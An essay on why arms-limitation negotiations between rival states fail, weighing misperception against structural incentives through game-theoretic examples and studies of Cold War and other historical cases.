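# Why arms-limitation talks fail: misperception, structural incentives and the lessons for AI

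## What do the two explanations claim?

Arms limitation is an agreement between states to cap or ban weapons, or the activity that produces them. Governments have signed a fair number of these agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the signatories' battleships and their fortified bases in the Pacific, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many other attempts failed, including some between governments that had good reason to want a limit. An arms race is expensive, may leave both sides no safer, and can end in a war neither wanted. The same problem now arises for advanced AI, because states may race even if they would all prefer a slower pace.

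One explanation for why two rivals fail to agree on a limit they both prefer is that their leaders misread each other. Each wrongly believes that the other means to attack or cheat, and so turns down a deal that would have served it well. The other explanation is that restraint can be too risky even for leaders who read each other correctly, because nobody can enforce the deal and a side that keeps it may suffer badly if the other does not. Contact and reassurance can correct a false belief, but they do little for a government that understands its rival and still finds it too risky to disarm.

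Both explanations assume that enemies can have something to agree about. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis called this the fundamental postulate of arms control. He argued that hostile states almost always share important military interests, because a war can leave both worse off than some other outcome would have.

A government may refuse to open arms-limitation talks, negotiators may meet for years without agreeing on a text, or a treaty may expire with nothing to replace it. Some of these failures are easy to explain. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes states that use negotiations to compete, for instance by pressing for limits that bind the rival more tightly than themselves. Negotiations between two governments are therefore weak evidence that both wanted a limit. Failure is puzzling only if both would have preferred some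 possible limit to the arms race they got.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Both explanations start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, John Herz (1950) argued that groups living side by side without a common authority have to worry that the others will attack, subjugate or annihilate them. To escape that danger, a group acquires power. This makes its neighbours less secure, so they prepare for the worst and acquire power of their own, which leaves the first group no safer than before and possibly less safe. Herz called this the "security dilemma". In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined it as the problem that many of the means by which a state tries to make itself safer make others less safe.

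Jervis compared this with private life. A householder who bars the windows or moves to a better neighbourhood alarms nobody except burglars, but states often have no such harmless option. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Between the world wars Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." He may well have meant it, but on Jervis's account the problem was what the fleet could do, whatever the British wished.

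Herz saw "kill or perish" as the issue at the bottom of social life, and nothing in his sequence requires anyone to be mistaken. The historian Herbert Butterfield, who developed a very similar idea at about the same time, saw a failure of understanding as the central problem. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) summarises him as arguing that leaders cannot enter into the fear that their own state arouses in others. They know that they mean no harm and cannot see how anyone could think otherwise, so they fail to recognise that the other side is arming in response to them. Butterfield called this the "irreducible dilemma".

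Herz was roughly the founder of the structural explanation, and Butterfield of the explanation from misperception. Butterfield was the more pessimistic of the two. According to *'To Put Oneself into the Other Fellow's Place'* (2008), a study of Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion, whereas Herz thought that adversaries could come to understand each other. So the explanation from misperception is not necessarily the more hopeful one, because a misreading that no leader can escape would be about as hard to cure as anarchy.

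The structural explanation claims that arms-limitation talks fail because of structural incentives, which are pressures from anarchy, geography, technology and the difficulty of monitoring. These pressures would act on any leader in the same position, wise or foolish.

### Mistakes and reasonable doubts

A misperception is a belief about a rival that is false or that the available evidence does not support. Uncertainty that matches the evidence is not a misperception. For example, a government with conflicting reports might put the chance that its rival is hostile at one in two and refuse a treaty. If archives later show that the rival was peaceful, the government missed a good deal without misperceiving its rival.

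Booth and Wheeler think much of the doubt between states can never go away, and they trace it to two sources. The first is that weapons are ambiguous, because defensive weapons can support an attack when their owner also has offensive ones. The administration of George W. Bush presented missile defence as protection against a limited strike by states such as Iran and North Korea, but critics abroad answered that, combined with American offensive missiles, it could one day support a disarming strike on their countries. The second source is that no government can fully know what another is thinking, and governments also keep secrets and sometimes deceive.

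A mistaken fear and a reasonable one look the same from the outside. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, a survey of game-theoretic models of conflict, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) represent fear by one number, the probability that the rival is a "bad type" who will act aggressively whatever anyone else does. They point out that the analysis is the same whether this number is the true probability or just what the other state believes. A state with good grounds for fear will therefore arm at the same level of fear as a state with none. Showing that a state was afraid and armed does little to establish misperception, so a historian has to find out both what its leaders believed and what the evidence in front of them supported.

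Scholars define the key terms differently. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "mistrust" for doubt about a rival's preferences or capabilities and "misperception" for faulty observation of its actions. By their usage, Jervis's 1976 book on misperception is mostly about mistrust. *Three Types of Spirals*, a set of teaching notes by Van Evera, defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds itself. The first type involves no misperception, because the state knows that its arming threatens others and "would avoid harm to others if it could, but it can't." The other two types come from blunders, either an exaggerated belief that threats make others comply or a false picture of what others care about. Van Evera reserves "security dilemma" for the first type, which he considers tragic, and "spiral model" for the other two. Booth and Wheeler use "security paradox" for cases where states that seek only safety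 end up less safe, and complain that others confuse this result with the security dilemma itself. *The cycle of insecurity* (Mitchell 2019) counts such disputes over definitions among the things that have obscured the idea.

The security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, whatever its intentions. A spiral is a process in which each side takes the other's defensive steps as proof of bad intent, so both arm and grow more hostile. This is roughly what Jervis meant by his "spiral model". The two terms are best kept separate because states can face the dilemma for decades without falling into a spiral.

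### When aims conflict, or the obstacle is at home

So far both states have been security seekers, which want only to be safe. A greedy state wants to gain territory or influence even when it is safe, and talks with one may fail because no limit suits both sides. Better information would then make a deal less likely, as it should. Jervis, writing on arms control, argued that although threats and insecurity may have caused the war in 1914, Britain's efforts to meet Germany's supposed security needs led to war in 1939. He also credited the breakthroughs of the Gorbachev years more to changes inside the Soviet Union than to technology, intellectual ingenuity or the balance of power. If he was right, the kind of government in Moscow contributed a good deal to some earlier failures.

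Domestic politics is the other rival explanation. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the view that arms makers and military organisations lobby for confrontation and shape how leaders think, so a government might reject a limit that would make the country safer because powerful groups inside it would lose. Sceptics reply that existing political quarrels give rise to these groups, so removing the lobby would not settle the quarrel. Neither rival explanation can be dismissed in advance, and a historical case that looks like misperception or structural pressure may turn out to have one of these causes instead.

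### Two games

Two small games show exactly how the two main explanations differ. In each game, two states choose whether to limit their arms or build more, without seeing each other's choice. The table shows how much one state values each outcome, using numbers invented for illustration. The values for its rival are the same with the roles reversed.

| Outcome | Worth in game 1 | Worth in game 2 |
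|---|---|---|
| Both limit | 4 | 4 |
| This state arms, the rival limits | 3 | 5 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| This state limits, the rival arms | 0 | 0 |

Game 1 is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch the stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Both states like mutual restraint best. Let *p* be the chance that the rival limits its arms. Limiting is then worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Limiting is at least as good as arming when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A state that thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival will limit will therefore arm, even though it would much prefer that both limited.

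In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, peace is possible in this game as long as neither side thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the other is a bad type. Greater doubt on one side is enough to make both arm. Suppose everyone knows state A is peaceful, but A thinks there is a one-half chance that B is a bad type. A arms out of fear. B can predict this, so it arms too, even though it knows A is peaceful.

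Even when two peaceful states fully trust each other's aims, one obstacle remains. Each will arm if it expects the other to arm, so both can get stuck arming. Talks can therefore help even two security seekers, because an agreement lets each side know what to expect. It also helps if one state can move first. Suppose A moves first and B responds after seeing what A did. If A limits, it gets 4 if B is a security seeker, which will limit too, and 0 if B is greedy. If A arms, it gets 2 either way. A should therefore limit if it thinks the chance that B is a security seeker is at least one-half, down from two-thirds. But if B would mistake A's restraint for arming one time in four, the threshold rises back to two-thirds.

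Game 2 changes only the payoff for arming while the rival limits, which is now 5. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Arming gives a state 5 instead of 4 if the rival limits, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival arms. Each state therefore arms whatever it believes about the other, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Correcting their beliefs about each other would not change this, because mistaken beliefs did not prevent the deal.

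States may value a lead at 5 for different reasons. A greedy state may want it for conquest, while a security seeker may want it as insurance because, as Jervis observed in his 1978 article, leaders who are content today cannot bind their successors, or even themselves. Game 2 therefore covers both the structural explanation and one form of a real conflict of aims, and only evidence about why a state wanted the lead can distinguish them.

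A change in the payoffs can rescue the second deal. Suppose that inspectors catch half of all cheating early enough for the victim to arm as well. Cheating is then worth the average of 5 and 2, which is 3.5, so mutual restraint at 4 is again the best outcome. The victim's payoff also rises, from 0 to an average of 1. A state now limits its arms if it thinks the rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, as in game 1. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect if a state that cheats now loses cooperation later. The two states still need trust, but in this example trust is useful only because of the monitoring.

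Real planners sometimes reason this way, but they can leave out the decisive payoff. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The author favoured building. He never mentioned the option of neither side building, which by his own account would have saved the money and left Britain's position unchanged. The memorandum therefore doesn't show whether Britain would have preferred that outcome to building alone, and that preference distinguishes game 1 from game 2.

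### The two test questions

For any failed negotiation, we can ask whether both sides would have accepted a deal if each had known the other's true aims. We can also ask whether they would have accepted a deal with their beliefs unchanged if cheating had been easier to detect or less rewarding.

A yes to the first question points to game 1, in which information was missing. It does not yet show misperception, because the leaders' doubts may have fitted the evidence they had. A no to the first and a yes to the second points to structural incentives. If both answers are no, a conflict of aims or domestic politics is a more likely explanation. Both answers can also be yes, because inspection also reduces the loss from trusting the wrong rival and so lowers the trust that game 1 requires. In that case either remedy might have worked, and there is no clear way to say which cause was the real one.

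These are counterfactual questions, and nobody can rerun the talks. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, noted that international relations scholars routinely test causes by imagining cases in which the cause is absent, although the method's standing is unclear. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) partly defends the practice, arguing that counterfactuals differ from ordinary causal claims about the past only in degree, because both depend on their assumptions, the logic linking cause to outcome, and their fit with the evidence.

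Arms talks add other difficulties. A government may have no single "true aim" to discover, if its members disagree or change their minds. Records may be missing, as many Soviet ones still are, and Booth and Wheeler remark that even with ample material and hindsight, historians still dispute what past leaders intended. The second question is also hard to answer because monitoring rarely improves without changing beliefs. A rival that agrees to admit inspectors gives some evidence of its aims by doing so. If it refuses, it may be hiding a violation, or it may only fear what else the inspectors would see.

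## How does misperception block an agreement?

When a rival makes or rejects an offer, a government has to work out why, and it usually starts from what it already believes about the rival. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information, especially if it is ambiguous, into their existing beliefs. He drew partly on experiments in which people took longer to recognise playing cards with reversed colours than normal cards, and sometimes mistook them for normal ones at first. An offer of restraint from a supposed enemy is similarly unexpected.

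### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two opposite ways misperception leads to conflict. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility. Each relies on threats to keep the peace, and the threats confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how firmly its opponents will resist, and their concessions encourage the mistake.

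Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, linked the spiral model to the First World War and the deterrence model to the Second, but warned that neither war fits its model closely. He thought Britain and France would still have fought Hitler even if all sides had read each other correctly.

The two models lead to opposite advice. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout on Jervis's book, describes the choice in terms of carrots and sticks. Suppose a government offers to cancel a new missile. A frightened rival may relax and cancel one of its own, as the spiral model predicts. An aggressor may instead conclude that its threats produced the concession, demand more, and ignore a later warning even though the government means it. If the government builds the missile, the aggressor may back down, but the frightened rival will probably arm. The government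 may then decide that one missile was too mild a response and build more.

According to the handout, concessions are most dangerous when the rival is strong, because a strong state is more likely to think its threats won them. They are also dangerous when they give the rival something that would help it take more later. An aggressor that does not see itself as one is harder to deal with. The handout gives the example of Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II, which it describes as forgetting each act of aggression as soon as it was over. Conciliation may be safer with such a state, because it will see firmness as unprovoked.

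### Four ways to misread an offer

Suppose state A has 100 bombers and state B has 60, and both want only security and would prefer a limit to an arms race. A proposes to freeze both forces at their present size. A's leaders know they will not attack and assume B knows it too, so they see no reason for B to object to the gap. B's leaders think the freeze would make their inferiority permanent, so they refuse. A's leaders cannot think of an innocent reason for the refusal and conclude that B wants superiority.

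A assumes that its peaceful intent is obvious, which is the mistake Butterfield described. In 1950, as American troops advanced towards the Yalu River on China's border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. Jervis writes that when China did intervene, American leaders thought only unremitting hostility could explain it. He also cites Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defence, who argued that the United States should build up its arms if it was unsure of Soviet intentions. If the Russians were aggressive, it would need the arms, and if they were not, it would only have wasted money. Perle left out the possibility that a peaceful Soviet Union would see the build-up as a threat.

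Now suppose that B starts building bombers to catch up, and offers to stop if A cuts its force to 80. A's leaders think B is building because it is aggressive, not because A has more bombers. They conclude that cutting their force would gain nothing, so they refuse. Jervis argued that governments tend to explain a rival's unwelcome behaviour by its motives, and often fail to see that the rival is acting out of fear of them. When the rival does what they want, however, they tend to credit their own influence. If B later softens its terms, A may therefore decide that pressure is working and hold out for more. Governments can also read a cooperative act as a threat. Jervis's example is John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who saw Khrushchev's arms cuts in the mid-1950s that way.

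While the talks continue, B's air force holds a large exercise that it planned a year earlier without telling the foreign ministry. A takes it for a deliberate threat. Governments tend to see others as more centralised and coordinated than they are, partly because they see only the final policy, not the bargaining behind it. When Washington and Berlin tried to settle a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s, their agents on the islands kept provoking each other. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy.

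Diplomats can also mistake a foreign ministry's view for that of the whole government. In 1918 the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was ready to act in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly to Foreign Minister Motono, who was in a minority on the question. In the bomber talks, B's diplomats might agree to a text in good faith and then lose the argument with their own air force. A would probably then accuse B of negotiating dishonestly.

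Finally, B offers equal ceilings of 80. A's planners assume that B will hide as many bombers as it can and that all of them will work, so they insist on having 20 more than B. B's planners do the same, so no pair of ceilings can satisfy both sides. *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub 2009) describes American estimates of adversary intent in the Cold War as analyses of capabilities combined with worst-case scenarios. Such estimates give little evidence of what a rival wants to do, because they are based on what it could do.

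Planning for the worst can be reasonable even without misperception. Suppose A puts the chance of B cheating at 10 per cent. A would lose 100 if B cheated, and 10 in needless arms if it turned down an honest offer. The expected loss is then 10 from accepting and 9 from refusing, so A should refuse even though it thinks B is probably honest. If the evidence supported only a 5 per cent chance of cheating, the expected losses would be 5 and 9.5, and A should accept. A's planners misperceive B if they forget that the worst case was an assumption and start to treat it as a forecast. Jervis similarly noted that leaders who overestimate hostility would not necessarily do better by correcting for it, because the two possible errors may differ greatly in the harm they do.

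Jervis's historical examples show that governments make these mistakes, but not how often. In 1968 he wrote only that there seemed to be more cases of leaders overestimating a rival's hostility than underestimating it. Twenty years later he still thought overestimation was the more common error, but pointed out that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations. Little is therefore known about whether states on good terms judge each other more accurately.

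### How trust can fall without a mistake

Suspicion can also grow between states that make no errors. Kydd showed this with a mathematical model of an arms race in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). Each state in the model is either greedy or a security seeker, and gathers imperfect intelligence about which kind the other is. Some security seekers therefore trust their rival and others fear it, and no state knows exactly how much its rival fears it. The states choose first whether to build arms and then whether to attack, and striking first gives an advantage. In the version that produces a spiral, greedy states and fearful security seekers build arms while trusting security seekers hold back, so a build-up is some evidence of greed but not proof of it.

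The following numbers are invented to show the reasoning. State A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is a security seeker, just above the two-thirds it needs to accept a deal in game 1. Security seekers arm 60 per cent of the time and greedy states always arm. A now sees B arm. Out of 100 rivals like B, 70 would be security seekers, and 42 of those would arm. All 30 greedy ones would arm too. The chance that B is a security seeker is now

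42 / (42 + 30) = 0.58.

A's trust has fallen from 70 to 58 per cent, so it turns down a deal it would have accepted before. If B is a security seeker, both have lost a deal they wanted, even though A reasoned correctly from what it saw. If B arms twice more, with the same chances each time, A's trust falls to 46 per cent and then to 34.

Suppose instead that A wrongly thinks only 10 per cent of security seekers arm. It expects just 7 of the 70 to arm, so when B arms, A's trust in B falls to 7 / (7 + 30), or 19 per cent. A government could easily make this error if it thought its own peaceful intent was obvious, because it would assume that a peaceful rival felt safe and had little reason to arm.

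Both observers will now reject the deal, so the refusal alone does not show which of them was mistaken. Their average trust across many rivals would. Of the 100 rivals, 28 would not arm, and because greedy states always arm, both observers would trust those 28 completely. Across all 100 rivals, the first observer's trust still averages 70 per cent, while the second's falls to about 42. Correct reasoning makes a state more suspicious of some rivals and less suspicious of others without changing the average, but the misreading makes it more suspicious overall. Historians studying a single negotiation cannot observe that average, so they need evidence of how often the government thought a peaceful rival would arm.

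### How costly signals can restore trust

State B can't convince state A that it is peaceful just by saying so, because a greedy state would say the same. Even private evidence may not help. Jervis cites the historian Seton-Watson, who thought that the most anti-Russian members of Disraeli's cabinet would have been reassured if they could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. Jervis replied that if the British had had such access, the Russians could have used it to deceive them, so the telegrams would not have been credible.

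A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. In the earlier games, a security seeker that wins its rival's trust gains 2, moving from mutual arming, worth 2, to mutual restraint, worth 4. A greedy state that wins trust and then cheats gains 3, moving from 2 to 5. Suppose B can scrap weapons useful mainly for invasion. If a security seeker would lose 1 by doing so and a greedy state would lose 4, only the security seeker will do it. If a greedy state would lose only 2, both kinds will do it and A learns nothing. If a security seeker would lose 3, even a peaceful B will refuse. As Kydd put it, a concession needs some middling level of risk to be persuasive without being too costly.

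A signal can still help if some greedy states would imitate it. Suppose every security seeker and half of the greedy states would scrap the weapons. The observer whose trust had fallen to 58 per cent now compares 42 security seekers with 15 greedy states, and its trust rises to 74 per cent, enough for a deal. The observer whose trust had fallen to 19 per cent compares 7 with 15, and its trust rises only to 32 per cent. To bring the first observer's trust back to two-thirds, B needs a signal that no more than 21 of the 30 greedy states would imitate, but for the second observer the limit is 3. B would have to give up much more to persuade the second observer, and a peaceful B may not be able to give up that much.

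Kydd found that weak states, and states that arms races and war would especially harm, are the most likely to hold back from building arms to signal good intentions. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, a laboratory test of his model, strongly supported the direction of the effects he predicted. Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War are the best-known possible example from history. But a signal works only if the other side notices it, and Jervis observed that people pay most attention to dramatic events, while restraint is often undramatic. American leaders drew few conclusions about Soviet aims from Moscow's willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty in 1955, or from its withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War.

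### Rivals that are both greedy and afraid

The spiral model assumes that the rival is frightened but not greedy, while the deterrence model assumes that it is greedy but feels safe. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) argued that greed and insecurity are separate features, and that the most important case both models overlook is a state that is both greedy and insecure. Threats may make such a state more dangerous, while concessions alone may tempt it. Glaser noted that the best policy toward it can be the same as when a government doesn't know which model applies. Jervis recommended that a government facing that uncertainty combine firmness with reassurance, so that its policy would not fail disastrously if its assumptions were wrong. An agreement might do this by limiting forces suited to invasion and leaving each side's defences alone, provided the two kinds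 of force can be told apart.

Glaser also distinguished the deterrence model from deterrence theory in general, which includes few claims about what the rival wants. The model assumes that the rival is very greedy, shares few interests with the defender and reads concessions as weakness. It also assumes that weakness in one dispute damages a state's credibility in others, and that the rival knows the defender has no aggressive aims. The last assumption misled A about its proposed freeze. A government that applies the deterrence model to a frightened rival will therefore misjudge both the rival's aims and how the rival sees it.

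Glaser argues that exaggerated fear can come from how a whole country evaluates its strategy, as well as from its leaders' psychology. A greedy government may justify expansion as self-defence and come to believe its own justification, or fail to see that its expansion provoked the alliance against it. He also argues that a rival's policy can change because power shifts between domestic groups, even if no leader learns anything. A conciliatory offer might therefore work by strengthening officials who already wanted a deal. He cites Jack Snyder's suggestion that talks on conventional forces could help civilians gain influence over Soviet defence policy, which the military had dominated.

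### When the hostile reading is right

Jervis criticized the early spiral theorists, including Charles Osgood and Amitai Etzioni. In 1968 he complained that they assumed the Soviet Union was basically satisfied with the status quo and offered little or no evidence for it. It is logical for a government to suspect a rival's proposals if it has reason to think the rival is aggressive. But someone who judges a rival correctly has not necessarily weighed the evidence better. Jervis thought that Churchill, who was right about the Nazis, fitted each of their actions into his existing beliefs much as Chamberlain did.

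Growing hostility is also weak evidence for the spiral model. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly serious threats through the 1930s, and misperceptions were common, but Jervis concluded that the threats mostly revealed aims that were already incompatible. Japan would risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States was willing to fight to avoid accepting that dominance. But evidence that a state wanted to expand does not rule out the spiral model. Glaser pointed out that critics who say Germany deliberately provoked the First World War would also have to show that insecurity was not its motive.

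In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis attributed the Cold War largely to a real conflict of interests rather than to misperception. He believed that more American conciliation might have brought a temporary détente, but that Soviet leaders would have kept trying to expand their influence as long as they saw opportunities and the United States remained capitalist. If he was right, American suspicion of Soviet aims was largely justified. Rejecting a particular arms limit could still have been a mistake, because even an expansionist state may want to save money or avoid a nuclear war.

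## Do leaders in fact misread their rivals?

Researchers have studied how common misperception is by surveying politicians, running experiments and reading large numbers of archived documents. *Perceived Images*, a book on American and Soviet perceptions from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the question of how much of the threat that drives nations to arm is real and how much comes from overestimating the other side's hostility. To answer this, researchers need to know what one government believed and what the other wanted, but few studies have good evidence on both.

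### Did each superpower mistake what the other wanted?

The psychologist Scott Plous tried to measure both. Scholars had usually modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, like game 2 above. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed the United States Senate and, because he could not question Soviet leaders, a group of "surrogate" Soviet elites. He also reviewed official declarations from both countries. He concluded that the two sides perceived the game differently, and that neither perception matched what the outcomes were really worth to them.

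Plous called this a "perceptual dilemma", which *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) defines by three conditions. Both sides like mutual reductions best, both see disarming while the other arms as the worst outcome, and each believes the other would most like to be the only one arming. Each state therefore has the payoffs of game 1, described earlier, but thinks its rival has those of game 2.

Suppose state A would happily limit its arms if state B did the same, but it expects B to arm in any case, so it arms too. B reasons in the same way. Each then sees the other arm, as it predicted, so neither has a reason to think it was wrong.

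If this describes the superpowers, the answer to the first test question is yes, because both would have accepted a deal had they known each other's aims. But two greedy states might give much the same survey answers. Few senators would tell a researcher that they wanted the United States to arm while the Soviet Union disarmed, and Soviet declarations were no more likely to admit the reverse. Each side would claim to like mutual reductions best and say that the other wanted superiority. Each would be misstating its own preference while describing its rival's correctly, but the survey results would look like a perceptual dilemma. This is harder to rule out because the surrogates' answers are not direct evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted.

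Plous's later article also limits how much his theory can explain. He wrote in 1993 that the two countries' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, and that the perceptual dilemma was the better model "now". If so, each side had read the other correctly for years. Misperception might explain why suspicion lasted after the preferences changed, but it would not explain most of the earlier failures.

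A ranking of outcomes also does not show how much a state prefers one to another. In game 1, a state should limit only if it thinks the probability *p* that its rival will limit is at least two-thirds. Suppose, for illustration, that being the only one to limit is worth −10 instead of 0, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Limiting is now worth 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*), and arming is still worth 2 + *p*, so the state should limit only if *p* is at least 12/13, or about 92 per cent. A government that correctly thought its rival was 80 per cent likely to keep a deal would accept in the first case and refuse in the second. Even if a survey showed that both sides liked mutual reductions best, it would not show that better information would have produced an agreement.

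For the 1993 article, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred, and he counted their answers as support for the perceptual dilemma. As outsiders, they had less reason to flatter either superpower, but they were still guessing what its leaders privately wanted. But in a separate survey, Australian parliamentarians, soldiers, business people and peace activists more often saw a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma, and many thought both superpowers were aggressive.

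An experiment can avoid the problem of hidden preferences by assigning preferences to the participants. Plous (1987) put some people in a prisoner's dilemma and others in a perceptual dilemma, and compared disarmament initiatives with a strategy of keeping to the status quo. The status quo strategy kept behaviour, attitudes and emotions competitive in both games. The initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. So restraint worked better where the obstacle was a false belief, as the theory predicts, although the experiment could not establish which game the superpowers were in. Plous later recommended a clear series of initiatives with a time limit. A time limit makes sense because it caps what a government can lose if its rival is greedy.

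### Judging an offer by who made it

People may also think less of a compromise because the other side proposed it. The psychologist Lee Ross called this "reactive devaluation", and his *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (1995) discusses it as one of the barriers to settling disputes. In an earlier experiment, Americans thought less of a nuclear arms-reduction proposal when they believed it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev than when the same proposal was attributed to someone else.

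Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, repeated the test with real peace plans. Israeli Jews rated their own government's plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it. The participants were living with the conflict, so the effect also occurs among people with something at stake. However, they were not negotiators, and their ratings could not block a deal.

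The judges may not have been making a mistake, because who wrote a plan is some evidence of what is in it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a treaty is worth 5 to state A, but a hidden loophole would lower its value by 10. If one in ten of A's own drafts has such a loophole and four in ten of B's do, a draft from A is worth 4 on average and a draft from B only 1. A would then be right to value the same text differently depending on who wrote it. The difference should shrink as A's lawyers and military planners study the text, and if it doesn't, bias is a more likely explanation. A member of the public who reads a summary therefore has a better excuse for relying on the author's name than a government with months to examine the terms.

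Maoz and colleagues also looked at whether people interpret a plan's terms differently depending on who they think wrote it. In an arms treaty, a government might take "prompt inspection" to mean two days in a friendly government's draft and two months in a rival's. If such differences cause the devaluation, more exact drafting could reduce it, and the two sides would have less need to trust each other first.

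In Israel, people's reactions to a proposal depended on their political views as well as their nationality. When the researchers attributed a proposal to a dovish Israeli government, both Arabs and Jewish hawks saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. A leader who makes a conciliatory offer may therefore have to overcome suspicion at home as well as abroad.

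Leaders can find it hard to reassure audiences at home and abroad at once. During the trade war between the United States and China, researchers at the University of Hong Kong tested ways for the Chinese government to present a retreat as a victory. Some reduced the public disapproval it would face at home for backing down. But if the United States claimed victory in the same terms, that could undo the effect, even when the United States was the one backing down. The experiment concerned a trade dispute, but leaders who sign an arms treaty also have to defend it at home, and each can hear what the other is claiming.

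In January 1986, Gorbachev announced a plan to abolish nuclear weapons in three stages, starting with a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons over five to eight years. According to the National Security Archive, some American officials dismissed it as largely propaganda, while President Reagan welcomed it. Gorbachev saw it as a way to revive talks that had stalled after the Geneva summit. By one account, he also used it to trap his own military into supporting deep cuts. If so, the sceptics misjudged him, although a sincere offer can also be good propaganda. Reagan and the sceptics both knew the offer came from Gorbachev, so its source alone can't explain why they disagreed.

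### The evidence leaders paid attention to

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how governments judged their rivals' intentions in three cases: the Carter administration's assessments of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, the Reagan administration's at the end of the Cold War, and Britain's assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

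She compared several accounts of how observers judge a rival's intentions. Under the "capabilities thesis", they look at the rival's military power, and under the "behaviour thesis", they look at its actions. Under her own "selective attention thesis", different observers find different signs credible, because leaders are guided by their own theories, expectations and needs, and intelligence services by their organisation's interests and habits. The records strongly supported her thesis and gave the other two mixed support.

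Leaders sometimes ignored costly signals and paid more attention to information that was easier to fake but more vivid, meaning personal or emotionally involving. In a *Princeton Alumni Weekly* Q&A about her later book, Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders rely heavily on face-to-face meetings and often ignore their own experts. Intelligence analysts concentrate on things such as military capability.

This is a problem for the theory that costly signals can restore trust. In the earlier example, a state scrapped weapons useful for invasion, and its rival's trust rose from 58 to 74 per cent, enough for a deal. If the rival's leader disregards the scrapping, trust will stay at 58 per cent and the leader will refuse. Suppose instead that the two leaders have a warm private meeting, and that a greedy leader could be just as charming as a peaceful one. The meeting is then no evidence of the rival's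 aims, so trust should stay at 58 per cent. If it rises to 74 anyway, the leader will sign, and the outcome will depend on luck. Real meetings may be more informative, because a leader may learn something about a counterpart in private that no analyst could learn from counting missiles.

The archives also suggest that a government may not hold a single view of its rival. The president may trust the rival because of a conversation while the intelligence service distrusts it because of its missiles, and either could be right. Yarhi-Milo's evidence is stronger than a survey in one respect, because it comes from the people making the decisions and much of it was written at the time. But all three cases concern American or British observers, so they are weak evidence of how Soviet leaders read Washington. And a leader who overlooked a signal might have rejected the treaty even without that mistake,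 because cheating would have been hard to detect or the Senate would have voted the treaty down.

Advisers do not necessarily correct a leader's errors. In a large experiment on how people interpret costly signals, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when new information arrived. If cabinets behave the same way, a rival's first moves may affect its reputation more than later concessions. Resolve is not the same as hostility, however. A government that thinks its rival is determined may arm more, but it may also decide that it cannot win an arms race and should settle.

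### Does it help to see the rival's point of view?

If leaders fail to see how they look to others, one obvious remedy is to imagine the rival's position. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* notes that a growing number of scholars and commentators think this would promote peace, and that the idea influenced the foreign policy doctrines of the Obama and Biden administrations.

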